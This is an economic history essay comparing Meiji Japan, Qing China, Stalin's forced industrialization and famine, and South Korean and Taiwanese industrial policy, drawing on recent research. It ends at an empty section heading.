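The reforms may still have succeeded, because bond prices reflect whether investors expect a government to repay. A school law could raise output twenty years later without making next year's interest payment any safer. Machikita and Okazaki looked at factories instead, using a 1902 census that recorded when each one had opened. Factories grew faster with each year of operation after the old regime ended, especially if they exported, used steam power or were corporations. The Besshi copper mine had produced about 500 tons a year for a century and a half. After the Restoration its owners could export freely, and they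 brought in a French engineer and steam engines. Output later passed 4,000 tons. The census covers only factories that still existed in 1902, so it misses any older workshops that the changes had ruined.

The downward revision of Meiji growth also raised estimates of how rich Japan was at the outset. Older estimates assumed that Japan's growth rate for 1885 to 1890 also applied back to 1874. In *How did Japan catch-up with the West?*, Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu (2025) reconstruct output in 1874 directly and use lower growth rates for later decades. Working back from modern incomes at a slower growth rate gives a higher starting point, which makes Japan 34 percent richer in 1874 than Maddison had estimated. On these figures, income per head rose by about half between 1721 and 1874, so the Meiji government inherited a growing economy.

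Japanese income per head began to catch up with Britain's only after 1890. It was 30 percent of the British level in 1874, 29 percent in 1890 and 33 percent in 1909. This timing fits the dates that Juhász and colleagues found for exports. In 1913 Japan still made only 2.5 percent of the world's manufactured exports.

Low pay helped Japanese firms sell abroad while they were still inefficient. In 1901 an industrial worker in Japan produced about 17 percent as much as one in Britain but earned a real wage only 11 percent as high, so labour cost Japanese firms about two-thirds as much per unit of output as British ones. The ratio stayed near two-thirds until the 1930s because wages rose roughly in step with productivity.

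### Why Qing China did not manage the same change

Qing China faced the same Western powers as Japan and had several apparent advantages, including a central bureaucracy and no hereditary ruling class like the samurai. Chinese officials such as Li Hongzhang also wanted economic development, as a review of Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence* notes, so a desire to modernise cannot explain the difference between the two countries.

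From 1861 to 1895, reformers in China's Self-Strengthening Movement built arsenals, shipyards, mines and schools of foreign languages, but left landownership and most education unchanged. Conservative officials denounced the reformers as traitors. In 1877 the authorities tore up the country's first working railway, 14.5 kilometres long, amid local unrest.

Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, attribute the difference partly to size. Japan was a moderately sized island country, so a single government could pool its resources against a threat from the sea. China had to defend a long coast against European navies and a land frontier against Russia, and one capital could not easily direct both. During the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed perhaps 20 million people between 1850 and 1864, the court let provincial leaders raise their own armies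 and taxes, and it never fully recovered that power. The same threat therefore led Japan to centralise its government and China to decentralise. Koyama and colleagues built their model to explain these two countries, but they argue that it also fits the fall of the Russian and Ottoman empires.

The Qing also had less state capacity, meaning a government's ability to raise taxes, staff its offices and carry out its decisions. Sng and Moriguchi suggest in *Asia's Little Divergence* that this was a long-standing result of China's size, because emperors could not watch distant officials closely enough to stop them extorting money from taxpayers, and so kept taxes low and government small. By 1884 Japan raised about eight times as much tax per head as China. In 1880 Japan spent 11 percent of its budget on education. To spend as much per head on schools, the Qing government would have needed almost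 all its revenue.

After China's Qing dynasty lost a war to Japan in 1895 and foreign armies occupied Beijing in 1900, it announced reforms modeled on Meiji Japan's. It abolished the civil service examination in 1905 and fell in 1912.

### Who bore the cost

Farmers paid for much of the Meiji reform through the land tax, and their sons served in the army. The conscription notice of 1872 described military service as a "blood tax", and rumours spread that officials would drain recruits' blood. Riots followed in western Japan in 1873, and in Mimasaka crowds also attacked and killed outcaste villagers, whom the government had recently freed from legal discrimination. Large protests against the land tax late in 1876 added to the pressure for the 1877 tax cut. As Koyama and colleagues stress, reform met considerable popular resistance in Japan as well as in China, and the Japanese government overcame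 it by force and persistence.

The government's bargain with landowners did not include their tenants. When the government cut the money supply in the early 1880s to stop inflation, farm prices fell and many smaller owners lost mortgaged land. In 1884 thousands of indebted farmers in Chichibu, north-west of Tokyo, attacked moneylenders and government offices before troops suppressed the uprising.

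The low wages that helped exporters went largely to women. Textile companies recruited girls and young women from farm households, often by paying their fathers an advance that the daughters had to work off. Cotton mills ran day and night in shifts of eleven or twelve hours. Many workers slept in crowded company dormitories that they could not freely leave, and tuberculosis spread there. Parliament did not pass a factory law until 1911. It took effect in 1916, and mills could still put women on night shifts until 1929.

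Japan's transformation also harmed people outside the country. Japan defeated China in 1895 and took Taiwan, then annexed Korea in 1910. The indemnity China paid supplied the reserves for Japan's new gold standard. According to Yamada, Japanese officials in Korea repeated the method they had used at home, pensioning off the aristocracy and steering it towards commercial rice farming.

The Meiji constitution placed the army and navy under the emperor's direct command, outside the cabinet's control. In the 1890s the Diet still regularly cut military budgets. By the 1930s civilian ministers could no longer restrain the officers who were leading Japan into war in China.

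## How the Soviet Union industrialized by force

The Meiji government paid for reform by taxing farmers' land, and it cut the tax when they protested. The Soviet government seized peasants' harvests and treated those who objected as enemies.

The Soviet Union began from a weak position after the revolution of 1917 and a civil war. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, estimate that GDP per head in 1921 was 63 percent below its 1913 level. During the civil war the ruling Bolsheviks had sent soldiers to seize grain, and peasants had responded by sowing less. In 1921 Lenin introduced the New Economic Policy (NEP), which let peasants sell their crops to private traders or the state at prices they accepted. The state kept the banks and large factories. By 1928 the economy had recovered most of its losses.

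Under the NEP the government could feed the cities only if peasants chose to sell. When factory goods became expensive relative to food in 1923, peasants sold less and ate more of what they grew. The government first tried to make factory goods cheaper, but in 1927 Stalin, who by then led the party, required villages to sell quotas of grain at prices the state set.

### How grain became factories

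From late 1929 officials forced peasants to give up their land, animals and tools and work on collective farms. This made grain easier to take because, as Naumenko explains in *Stalin's Famine*, an inspector can search one collective granary more easily than a hundred separate barns. The state took its share first, then the farm set aside seed and fodder, and the members divided what was left. The government could therefore take the entire surplus. By the summer of 1932 more than 60 percent of rural households lived on collective farms.

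The government removed the peasants it expected to resist most, whom it called kulaks, meaning the better-off. Between 1929 and 1931 this campaign hit about one million of the country's 25 million peasant households. *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (Cheremukhin, Golosov et al., 2014) describes the victims as the most successful and knowledgeable farmers. The state exiled some of them and shot others.

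The state paid collective farms little for their grain and charged consumers much more for food. It collected the difference as a sales tax, which helped pay for new factories. It also exported about 5 million tonnes of grain in each of 1930 and 1931 to buy foreign machines. American engineers modelled the steelworks at Magnitogorsk on one in Gary, Indiana, and Ford helped set up a car plant at Gorky. This was catch-up growth, like Japan's, but much of the burden fell on people who had no say in it.

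The factories also needed workers. Collectivization and hunger drove peasants off the land, while the cities offered wages and ration cards. City people bought most goods at low ration prices, while peasants paid far higher "commercial" prices for the same goods. So many people left the villages that in December 1932 the government introduced internal passports. During 1933 officials issued them to townspeople but not to most collective farmers, who could no longer legally settle in a city without permission.

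The first five-year plan, launched in 1928, gave factories ambitious output targets. If a factory lost money, the state usually covered the loss, an arrangement economists call a soft budget constraint. Managers therefore kept hiring until they met their targets, even when a private firm would have stopped because another worker would cost more than he produced.

The Soviet Union used much of heavy industry's output to build more heavy industry. Allen's *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution* estimates that the share of machines and materials used to expand the industries that made them rose from 7 percent in the 1920s to 23 percent in the mid-1930s. With this investment, civilian industrial output grew 2.6-fold and arms output 70-fold between 1928 and 1941, according to figures cited in Harrison's *Stalinist Industrialisation and the Test of War* (1990).

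### Falling harvests and famine

Collectivization damaged the farms that were supposed to fund industrialization. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the numbers of cattle and horses roughly halved between 1928 and 1933. The country did not yet have enough tractors to replace the horses that pulled its ploughs. Peasants also had little reason to grow more than they needed to survive, since the state would take the rest.

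The 1931 harvest was poor. News of starvation reached Moscow, but the government did not lower its demands for grain, and hungry peasants ate their seed grain. The next harvest was even smaller. Starvation deaths peaked in early 1933.

Even so, the country had enough grain to prevent mass starvation. Official harvest figures for these years are too high, so *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2021) reconstructs the true ones. The state physically counted the grain it collected, and a secret report for top officials recorded what share of the harvest this was. For example, if the state collected 4 million tonnes and this was 40 percent of the harvest, the harvest was 10 million tonnes.

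According to the corrected figures, Ukraine grew enough in 1932 to feed itself, and the other republics grew enough to feed the rest of the country. The state took more than 40 percent of Ukraine's grain. Naumenko adds that the Soviet harvest of 1932 was almost twice as large as in 1921 and similar to the 1936 harvest, after which there was no mass starvation.

Markevich and colleagues then compared death rates across the provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus over many years. Provinces that grew less grain per head did not lose more people, as they should have if poor harvests had caused the deaths. Death rates rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in the population. In 1933, a province where everyone was Ukrainian would have had about 50 more deaths per 1,000 people than a province with no Ukrainians. The normal death rate was about 20 per 1,000.

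This pattern is unlikely to reflect something else about the places where Ukrainians lived. It was absent from the last big tsarist famine, in 1892. It held in Russia and Belarus when the researchers left Ukraine out. Death rates jumped at Ukraine's border with Russia, but the jump vanished once the researchers adjusted for each district's ethnic mix. When two provinces had the same harvest, the state took more grain from the one with more Ukrainians, which accounts for about half the effect on deaths.

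The 2023 version of the study estimates that up to 92 percent of famine deaths in Ukraine would not have happened if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other groups. The estimate is based on the ethnic make-up of places because nobody recorded famine deaths by ethnicity. In the abstract of the later journal article, Markevich and colleagues say only that bias "contributed to" high Ukrainian mortality.

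Naumenko (2021) studied Ukraine alone in *The Political Economy of Famine* and found that weather explains at most 8.1 percent of excess deaths, and collectivization up to 52 percent. Officials collectivized Ukrainian districts more intensively than others, so the same death can count towards both the 52 percent and the 92 percent.

Historians still dispute whether Stalin meant to starve Ukrainians. Some, like the Ukrainian government, call the famine a genocide. Robert Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who wrote a standard history of it, think grain was short and the government had no such aim. Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians. But in August 1932 he wrote that the government "could lose Ukraine", and in December a secret decree blamed Ukrainian nationalists for sabotaging grain collection.

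In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the neighbouring North Caucasus to stop peasants leaving. Quotas set too high could be a planning mistake, but trapping people in a region where they were already starving is harder to explain that way.

Kazakhs, like Ukrainians, suffered out of proportion. In Kazakhstan, where many people lived by herding and lost their animals, 1 to 1.5 million died, most of them ethnic Kazakhs. Kazakhstan lost a larger share of its population than any other republic. Markevich and colleagues found that other minorities died at about the same rate as Russians, but they had to leave Kazakhstan out because it has no reliable death records for those years.

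### Estimates of the dead

Zhuravskaya and colleagues gathered estimates of deaths from famine and repression between 1922, when Stalin became head of the party organisation, and 1952. They left out losses from the Second World War because nobody can work out what share of them was due to his policies.

| Cause of death | Range of estimates |
|---|---|
| Famine, 1932–33 | 5 to 10.8 million |
| Famine, 1946 | 1 to 1.5 million |
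| Political executions, 1922–52 | 0.8 to 1 million |
| Deaths in the Gulag (labour camps and colonies), 1930–53 | 1.6 to 1.8 million |

The lower figures add up to 8.4 million deaths and the upper figures to 15.1 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 1932–33 famine, when officials failed to register many deaths, especially of infants. One estimate adds 800,000 to 850,000 prisoners who died soon after the camps released them on medical grounds.

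More than three-quarters of the executions took place in 1937 and 1938, during the purge known as the Great Terror. The state also deported at least 5.8 million people, including about 2.5 million kulaks and more than 2 million members of ethnic groups it distrusted.

### Why bad news came too late

Soviet planners set quotas using reports from officials whose careers, and sometimes lives, depended on meeting the quotas. Officials who reported a small harvest risked arrest, while reporting a big one pleased their superiors but made the next quota harder to fill. In the summer of 1932, party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts told their superiors that the quotas were too high, which Stalin took as a sign of disloyalty. Where villages missed their quotas, the authorities arrested local Communists, seized all kinds of food and deported peasants.

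Peasants had good reason to hide grain, and officials in Moscow could not easily tell a village that was hiding food from one that had none, because both delivered too little and pleaded hunger. Stalin assumed the peasants were hiding grain. In May 1933, with deaths near their peak, he wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that they were waging a "silent war" on the Soviet state. A state that treats every shortfall as sabotage tries to take more grain as the shortage gets worse.

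The ban on trading food made matters worse. In a market, high prices would have shown where grain was scarce and drawn food there. Naumenko points out that a village with food to spare had reason to keep quiet, because officials would take more if it revealed the surplus.

Stalin knew enough to cut the 1932 quotas several times, but the cuts were too small and relief came late. In the spring and summer of 1933 the government sent Ukraine 176,000 tonnes of grain, about 8 percent of the gap between what the state had left there and what people needed to survive.

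After the famine the government tied quotas to the area each farm was supposed to sow, so that peasants knew in advance what they would owe. It let them keep small plots and some animals, and sell any surplus at free prices. Harvests recovered, though the government still hid what had happened in its published statistics. The 1937 census counted millions fewer people than Stalin had led the country to expect. He suppressed it and had its organisers arrested, and some were shot.

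China's Communist government repeated much of this in the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958. It forced peasants into communes, moved millions of them into industry and rewarded local officials for reporting exaggerated harvests. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the real figure was about 200 million. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign. Mao Zedong dismissed him, which discouraged others from reporting bad news, and heavy grain collection continued. Estimates of the famine deaths run from 16.5 million to 45 million. In 2005 the economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang attributed about a third of the fall in grain output to moving resources out of farming, and more than a quarter to taking so much grain that peasants were too weak to work properly. In 2015 Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that rural death rates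 were higher in regions that grew more food per head, the opposite of what one would expect if failed harvests had caused the famine. The state had based its quotas on expected harvests and taken a larger share from productive regions, so when output fell short those regions kept too little. The main difference from the Soviet famine is that deaths in China did not follow ethnic lines.

### Would Russia have grown without Stalin?

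The economist Alec Nove asked in 1964 whether Stalin had been necessary. Answering this requires a counterfactual, and the most detailed attempt is by Cheremukhin and his colleagues Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski. They built a model of an economy with two sectors, farming and everything else, and used it to measure what economists call wedges.

A wedge is the gap between how a smoothly working market would allocate workers or money and how an economy actually allocates them, expressed as if it were a tax. Suppose an extra factory worker produces goods worth 100 roubles a month but earns 40. A rival firm could offer 50 and still profit, so competition should push wages up towards 100. If wages stay at 40, something must be stopping firms from competing, and the wedge measures how strong that obstacle is.

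For the choice between farm and factory work, the wedge is:

labour wedge = (U_M × F_M) / (U_A × F_A)

F is the extra output from one more worker, U is how much consumers value one more unit of that output, and M and A stand for manufacturing and agriculture. If the result is 1, moving a worker from one sector to the other would not make consumers better off. If it is above 1, too few people work in factories. The wedge can come from distorted consumer markets, from employers paying workers less than they produce, or from barriers that keep people on the farm.

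Cheremukhin and colleagues calculate that the labour wedge in Russia before 1913 was equivalent to a tax of 1,050 percent. Most of it came from the gap between what factory workers produced and what they earned, and much less came from barriers to leaving the village. This suggests that monopolies were holding back output. Anyone wanting to found a joint-stock company needed special permission from the tsar, and cartels dominated industries such as steel and oil.

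Stalin's output targets removed much of this wedge by forcing factories to expand where cartels had held back. But productivity suffered in both sectors. In 1928 farming employed most Soviet workers but produced only 48 percent of GDP, according to the 2017 version of the study. On those figures, moving 20 percent of all workers from farming into other jobs would have raised GDP by 69 percent if each sector had stayed as productive as before. The 2014 draft estimates that about 30 percent moved, which by the same arithmetic should have doubled GDP. On Allen's figures, GDP rose by only about 72 percent between 1928 and 1939, even with all the new machinery.

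The model compares the Soviet record with three other paths:

- Tsarist trend: Russia continues to grow as it did from 1885 to 1913. Soviet GDP per head ends up close to this path.
- Japan: Russia follows Japanese policies and matches Japan's productivity growth between the wars. It does much better than the Soviet Union did.
- NEP: peasants stay free to sell their grain after 1928. If productivity grows at the tsarist rate of 0.5 percent a year, the Soviet economy catches up with this path by the end of the 1930s and may overtake it. If productivity grows at Japan's 2 percent, the NEP path is far ahead.

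The working paper *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* also estimated how Stalin's policies affected people's welfare, compared with the tsarist trend. It found a loss equivalent to 24 percent of consumption from 1928 to 1940 and a gain equivalent to 16 percent after 1941. For someone born in 1928, the net effect was a loss of 1 percent. The later gain is projected from the economy of the late 1930s, and none of the figures account for the people who died.

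The 2017 version of *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* compares the tsarist and Soviet paths by GDP per head and omits the welfare comparison. In the Broadstreet interview *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, Guriev says that Stalin's economy grew only slightly above the tsarist trend. He estimates that if Russia had kept the tsarist economy but removed its barriers to competition, GDP per head in 1940 would have been about 50 percent higher than the Soviet figure.

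### Robert Allen's more favourable account

The economic historian Robert Allen thinks the growth Russia had under the tsars would not have lasted. His 2003 book, *Farm to Factory*, ranks the Soviet Union just behind Japan among the developing economies of the twentieth century. On his account, Russia grew before 1913 largely because world wheat prices were rising. Those prices collapsed between the wars, and other wheat exporters such as Argentina and Australia stagnated or declined. Ivan Korolev's 2021 forecast, which Zhuravskaya and colleagues discuss, gives Allen some support. Korolev used the growth of other countries to predict Russia's growth without the revolution. In most versions, Russia was poorer by the end of the 1930s than the Soviet Union actually was, though the forecast is uncertain that far ahead.

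Allen used a model with about fifty equations to estimate how much each Soviet policy added to GDP in 1939. His baseline was a market economy that invested as the country had in the 1920s. Shifting investment to heavy industry raised GDP by 21 percent, and soft budget constraints added another 20 percent. Collectivization added only 5 percent more and left people consuming less than they would have without it. Allen therefore admires the planned investment but calls collectivization a human catastrophe with "at most meagre economic returns". Cheremukhin's team largely agrees with him on this.

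Scholars disagree more about living standards. Allen estimates that consumption per head rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s. Wages fell in most urban jobs, but peasants who moved to the cities still consumed much more than they had in the village, and they received most of the gain. Critics doubt his food figures, which he calculated by subtracting other uses from farm output. Davies and colleagues prefer surveys of what Soviet households ate, and Wheatcroft's work on such surveys shows that calorie intake fell somewhat between the wars. Guriev objects to the simulations because Allen had to fix in advance details such as how investment was divided between sectors, which the newer model calculates.

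### The argument from victory in 1945

In February 1946 Stalin said that victory in the Second World War had vindicated rapid industrialization, collectivization and the suppression of his opponents. Harrison takes the industrial part of this argument seriously. The Soviet Union won partly because it could keep producing weapons after it had lost most of those it started with, and that required steel, fuel, railways and engineering works as well as arms factories. Nove had suggested that a less brutal government might have made up for having fewer factories by being more popular. Harrison doubts this, since loyal soldiers without weapons would not have lasted long, as Russia found in the First World War.

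But Harrison also points out that the Soviet Union fought the decisive battles with no more than two-thirds of the factories, machines and other capital it had in 1940. The Germans had captured much of the rest, because hurried planners had put new plants in the western and southern regions, where building was cheaper. Workers had to dismantle up to an eighth of the country's industrial assets and move them east, mostly between July and November 1941. Harrison thinks a slower programme that built more in the interior would probably have served the country better in the war.

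The Soviet victory in the Second World War is a much weaker defence of collectivization than of industrialization. Allen estimates that collectivization added about 5 percent to GDP by 1939, so most of the industrial growth that supplied the army would have happened without it.

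## How South Korea and Taiwan tied state support to results

From the 1960s on, South Korea's government, like the Soviet Union's, set industrial targets and punished failure. It judged firms by their exports, which managers could not easily fake, while Soviet planners relied on reports from factory managers who had strong reasons to lie. South Korea lent at low interest rates to firms that exported and could cut off firms that did not. Taiwan's government also pushed exports but intervened less in individual firms.

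Political scientists call this kind of government a developmental state. It makes economic growth its first aim, gives real power to a few agencies of able officials, and steers private firms instead of taking them over or leaving them alone. The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson introduced the idea in a 1982 book about Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. Alice Amsden took a similar approach to South Korea in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), as did Robert Wade to Taiwan in *Governing the Market* (1990). All three disagreed with economists who credited East Asian growth mainly to free markets. Amsden's main point was that South Korea demanded results in return for its subsidies, unlike many other governments that subsidised industry.

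### Land reform and schools

Both governments began by breaking up landlords' holdings. Tenants worked about two-thirds of South Korea's farmland in 1945. The American occupation sold tenants the land that Japanese colonists had owned, and from 1950 the new Korean government made landlords sell any land above about three hectares. Inflation during the Korean War then wiped out most of the value of the bonds the landlords had received.

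Taiwan's rulers had a more pressing motive. The Nationalist Party, or Kuomintang, fled there in 1949 after losing China's civil war to Communists who had promised peasants land. That year it capped rents at 37.5 percent of the harvest. From 1951 it sold farmers public land, most of it taken from Japanese colonists and their sugar companies. In 1953 it bought out larger landlords and sold their fields to the tenants. Between 1950 and 1961 the share of tenant households fell from 36 to 22 percent, and rice yields rose by more than 40 percent.

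Historians long attributed the rise in yields to the reform. Kim and Wang tested this across about 250 townships in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (2024). Some townships had more public land to sell because the Japanese had owned more land there. Others had many holdings just above rather than just below the three-hectare limit, so the 1953 law broke up more of their farms.

The public land sales raised yields. Farmers who no longer had to grow sugar cane could plant a second rice crop, but this explains at most a sixth of the increase. The more famous 1953 reform had no detectable effect on yields. In the average township it cut the typical farm from about half a hectare to 0.2 hectares, too little to grow enough rice for one adult. Women from these areas took jobs in factories, especially textile mills. Kim and Wang think fertiliser and better rice varieties, which American aid helped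 to pay for, probably did more to raise yields.

Because this method compares townships, it would miss a benefit that reached the whole island equally, such as landlords losing influence in national politics. But Huang (2015), in *Taiwan's Exaggerated Land Reform, and the Related Ideological Struggle*, is also sceptical, arguing that farm output had been rising throughout the century and that the 1953 law covered only a fifth of private farmland. The political benefits to the government are clearer. Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025), in *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine*, found that the reforms raised electoral support for the Kuomintang, and *Redistributing Power* describes how the regime used farmers' associations to win over the people who had received land.

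People in Taiwan left farming quickly, whatever land reform contributed. Farming's share of jobs fell from 56 percent around 1950 to 13.7 percent in 1988, or about 11 points a decade, according to Mao and Schive's *Agricultural and Industrial Development in Taiwan*.

Schooling spread just as fast. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1994) reports that about a quarter of workers in each country had at least some secondary education in 1966. By 1990 the figure was 75 percent in South Korea and 68 percent in Taiwan. Older engineers in both places had usually learned Japanese at school under colonial rule, so they could read the technical books translated into Japanese since the nineteenth century.

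### Credit for exporters

General Park Chung-hee, who seized power in South Korea in 1961, put the commercial banks under state control. State loans were clearly valuable to businesses. *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) reports that unofficial lenders in the 1970s charged 30 to 40 percent a year, when inflation averaged 14.5 percent. Firms also needed the government's permission to borrow abroad, and the government guaranteed the loans it approved.

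An exporter with a foreign order could borrow at a fraction of the normal interest rate by taking the buyer's letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay on delivery, to a Korean bank. At first every industry could use the scheme, from wigs to cotton textiles. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) counts at least 38 export incentives before 1973, which officials applied almost uniformly.

Park chaired a monthly meeting at which ministers and business leaders compared exports with their targets. A firm that kept falling short risked losing its loans or facing a tax inspection. Amsden gives the example of Shinjin, once a bigger carmaker than Hyundai. Shinjin could not keep up with its competitors after oil prices jumped in 1973, and the state, as its banker, transferred its holdings to Daewoo.

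Cheap credit was a rent, as the samurai's stipends had been, but South Korea's government made it harder for firms to keep it through political connections alone. According to *From catch-up to frontier* (2024), the government also supported several firms in the same market instead of a single favourite, so they had to compete with one another.

Exports were a good test because an American department store would not pay for shirts that fell apart, whatever Korean officials reported. Customs officers in both countries also recorded the shipments. A Soviet factory, by contrast, could meet its target with bad steel because the state was the customer.

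Exporters could still game the test. A company could sell abroad at a loss and recover the money from customers at home, who had few alternatives. *Engineering Economy* (2026) describes very high tariffs on consumer goods and very low ones on the machinery that industry needed, which let firms earn monopoly profits at home and reinvest them. Korean shoppers therefore paid for some of the export success. Export totals also included the value of imported materials, so a factory that sewed foreign cloth into shirts looked more productive than it was.

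### Conglomerates in South Korea, small firms in Taiwan

Much of South Korea's credit went to chaebols, large family-controlled groups of companies such as Hyundai and Samsung. Chaebols could not own banks, which kept them dependent on the government. They could use the profits of an established business to cover a new one's losses for years, which suited shipbuilding and carmaking.

The Kuomintang was less interested in creating rich private groups. Its leaders came from the mainland, and most local business owners were Taiwanese. The government kept the banks and much of heavy industry under state ownership, while small family firms produced a large share of exports. These firms often borrowed from relatives or informal lenders.

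Small firms in Taiwan could not afford much research, so the government did it for them. In 1973 it founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute, which licensed chip-making technology from the American company RCA and trained engineers to use it. The institute then helped set up private companies, including TSMC, which was founded in 1987 and now makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

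The chaebol became harder for the government to discipline as they grew. By the 1990s the largest groups employed so many people and owed the banks so much that officials could not easily let one fail. At the end of 1997 the thirty largest had debts averaging about five times their shareholders' capital. Several collapsed during that year's Asian financial crisis, and South Korea needed an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund. Taiwan's firms, which had less debt, came through the crisis with much less damage.

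### The heavy industry drive, 1973 to 1979

In January 1973 Park began to favour particular industries, largely for military reasons. President Nixon had announced in 1969 that America's Asian allies must take more responsibility for their own defence, and by 1971 he had withdrawn 20,000 of the American troops in South Korea. North Korea was arming, and the South had no arms industry. Park's government chose steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The World Bank had already helped to block one steel mill, on the grounds that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel".

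"Policy loans", with interest rates about 5 percentage points below ordinary ones, made up half of all domestic credit. Favoured industries also got tax breaks and paid little or no duty on imported equipment. The drive ended after Park's intelligence chief assassinated him in October 1979.

Lane used this sudden start and end to estimate what the drive achieved. He compared targeted with untargeted manufacturing industries from 1967 to 1986. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

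effect = (change in targeted industries since 1972) − (change in other industries since 1972)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all manufacturers equally, such as a world recession. Output in the targeted industries grew by over 100 percent more than in the others, and output per worker ended up more than 15 percent higher. The other industries kept growing, and those that bought targeted products such as steel did especially well. Targeted industries were also 10 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage, meaning that their products made up a larger share of Korea's exports than of world exports. Most of this export success came after the subsidies ended in 1979.

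Targeted and untargeted industries had similar trends before 1973, and the targeted industries did not rise in the same way in other countries. This makes it less likely that heavy industry would have expanded anyway as South Korea grew richer. Lane's study doesn't compare these gains with the cost of the drive or estimate its effect on the economy as a whole.

Choi and Levchenko studied individual firms using loan contracts from the national archives. Between 1973 and 1979 the government approved 369 foreign loans to manufacturers, together worth 17 percent of the country's 1972 GDP. The average interest rate was 9 percent, or about 1 percent after adjusting for American inflation. Only 9 percent of the firms in their data received one of these loans.

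The government might have picked firms that were going to succeed anyway. The drive also favoured nine areas in the south-east, which were far from the North Korean border and included Park's birthplace. To account for the selection problem, the study compares heavy industry with other industries inside those areas, then makes the same comparison elsewhere. If heavy industry did unusually well only in the favoured areas, the loans are the likely reason.

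On the most cautious estimate, doubling a firm's subsidised credit raised its annual sales growth by about 0.6 percentage points until 1982 and 0.3 points from then until 2009. The average loan lasted only six years, so the effect persisted long after repayment. Recipients eventually became more productive and did not simply charge higher margins. Choi and Levchenko attribute this to learning by doing, in which firms that produced more early on became better at it.

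The statistical basis is somewhat fragile. In several versions of the analysis, being in a favoured industry and area predicts who received loans less strongly than researchers normally require, although the long-run result survives tests designed for that problem. Choi and Levchenko also had to use an economic model to estimate the benefit to the whole country, and it implies that South Korea's welfare would have been 3 to 4 percent lower without the drive. If that is right, the drive was worthwhile but accounts for very little of the twelve-fold rise in income between 1960 and 1995.

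Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, agree that the targeted industries grew faster, but find that total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, did not. Too much money and labour went to the wrong factories, especially new ones. This need not contradict Choi and Levchenko, since a loan can improve the firm that receives it even if another firm would have used the money better. The 2021 study also ends in the 1980s, before most of the long-run gains that Choi and Levchenko found.

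### More inputs or better methods?

Young asked how much of East Asia's growth came from using more workers and machines, and how much from using them better. His method, growth accounting, subtracts the contribution of each input from the growth of output:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

South Korea's GDP per head grew by about 6.9 percent a year from 1966 to 1990. A larger share of the population had jobs, partly because families had fewer children and more women took paid work, so output per worker grew more slowly, at 5.7 percent. Excluding agriculture, and so the gain from moving workers off farms, lowers the rate to 5 percent, and adjusting for better education lowers it to about 4. Investment had also risen from around 5 percent of GDP in the early 1950s to nearly 40 percent by 1991. After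 subtracting the effect of this capital, Young estimated productivity growth at about 1.7 percent a year in South Korea and between 2 and 3 percent in Taiwan. These rates were respectable, but some European and Latin American economies had matched them.

In 1994 the economist Paul Krugman compared East Asia's growth with the Soviet Union's, arguing that growth based on ever more inputs must eventually slow. Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, checked Young's productivity estimates using wages and returns on capital rather than the quantities of labour and capital. If a country keeps adding machines without learning to use them better, each new machine should earn less. Hsieh's estimate for South Korea was close to Young's, but his estimates of annual productivity growth were a percentage point higher for Taiwan and over two points higher for Singapore.

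Other critics accept the arithmetic but dispute what it implies. Park and Lau (2015) divide the field into those who stress the accumulation of capital and those who stress the assimilation of foreign technology. On the second view, the investment was productive only because firms were learning. A Korean shipyard that bought a crane and learned to build tankers was both accumulating and assimilating, and growth accounting attributes to the crane part of the growth that the learning made possible. This seems to me a fair criticism of using Young's numbers to judge government policy. Getting a poor country to invest nearly 40 percent of its income productively is itself a large achievement.

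### Aid, colonial rule and failed imitators

American help could explain part of the success. Aid paid for most of South Korea's imports in the 1950s, and Choi and Levchenko note that the country also received economic and military support in return for sending about 326,000 soldiers to the Vietnam War. The United States later bought close to half of South Korea's exports, and tying state support to exports works only if a rich country is willing to buy them. But the Philippines also had American aid and access to the American market, and it grew much more slowly.

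Some scholars trace the success to Japanese colonial rule, which ended in 1945. Kim and Wang describe how the colonial government surveyed Taiwan's land, settled who owned it and built up the sugar industry. By the 1930s Taiwan and Korea supplied 98 percent of Japan's imported rice. Japan also served as a model after independence. Lane found that South Korea's planners borrowed parts of their heavy industry drive from a Japanese plan of 1958. Copying a somewhat more advanced country made it easier to choose industries, an advantage that the most advanced economies don't have. But colonial rule cannot fully explain the success, because North Korea inherited most of the peninsula's heavy industry and ended up far poorer than the South.

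Similar policies have often disappointed elsewhere. VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* (2017) describes industrial policy's record in Latin America and Africa as lacklustre, with rent-seeking undermining many schemes. Malaysia founded a national carmaker, Proton, in 1983 and protected it with high tariffs. Proton dominated the home market for years but never became a major exporter, and the government kept supporting it. Hyundai, by contrast, began selling cars in the United States in 1986. The comparison fits Amsden's argument about discipline but does not prove it, because Malaysia also had a smaller home market and fewer engineers.

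### Who paid for the growth

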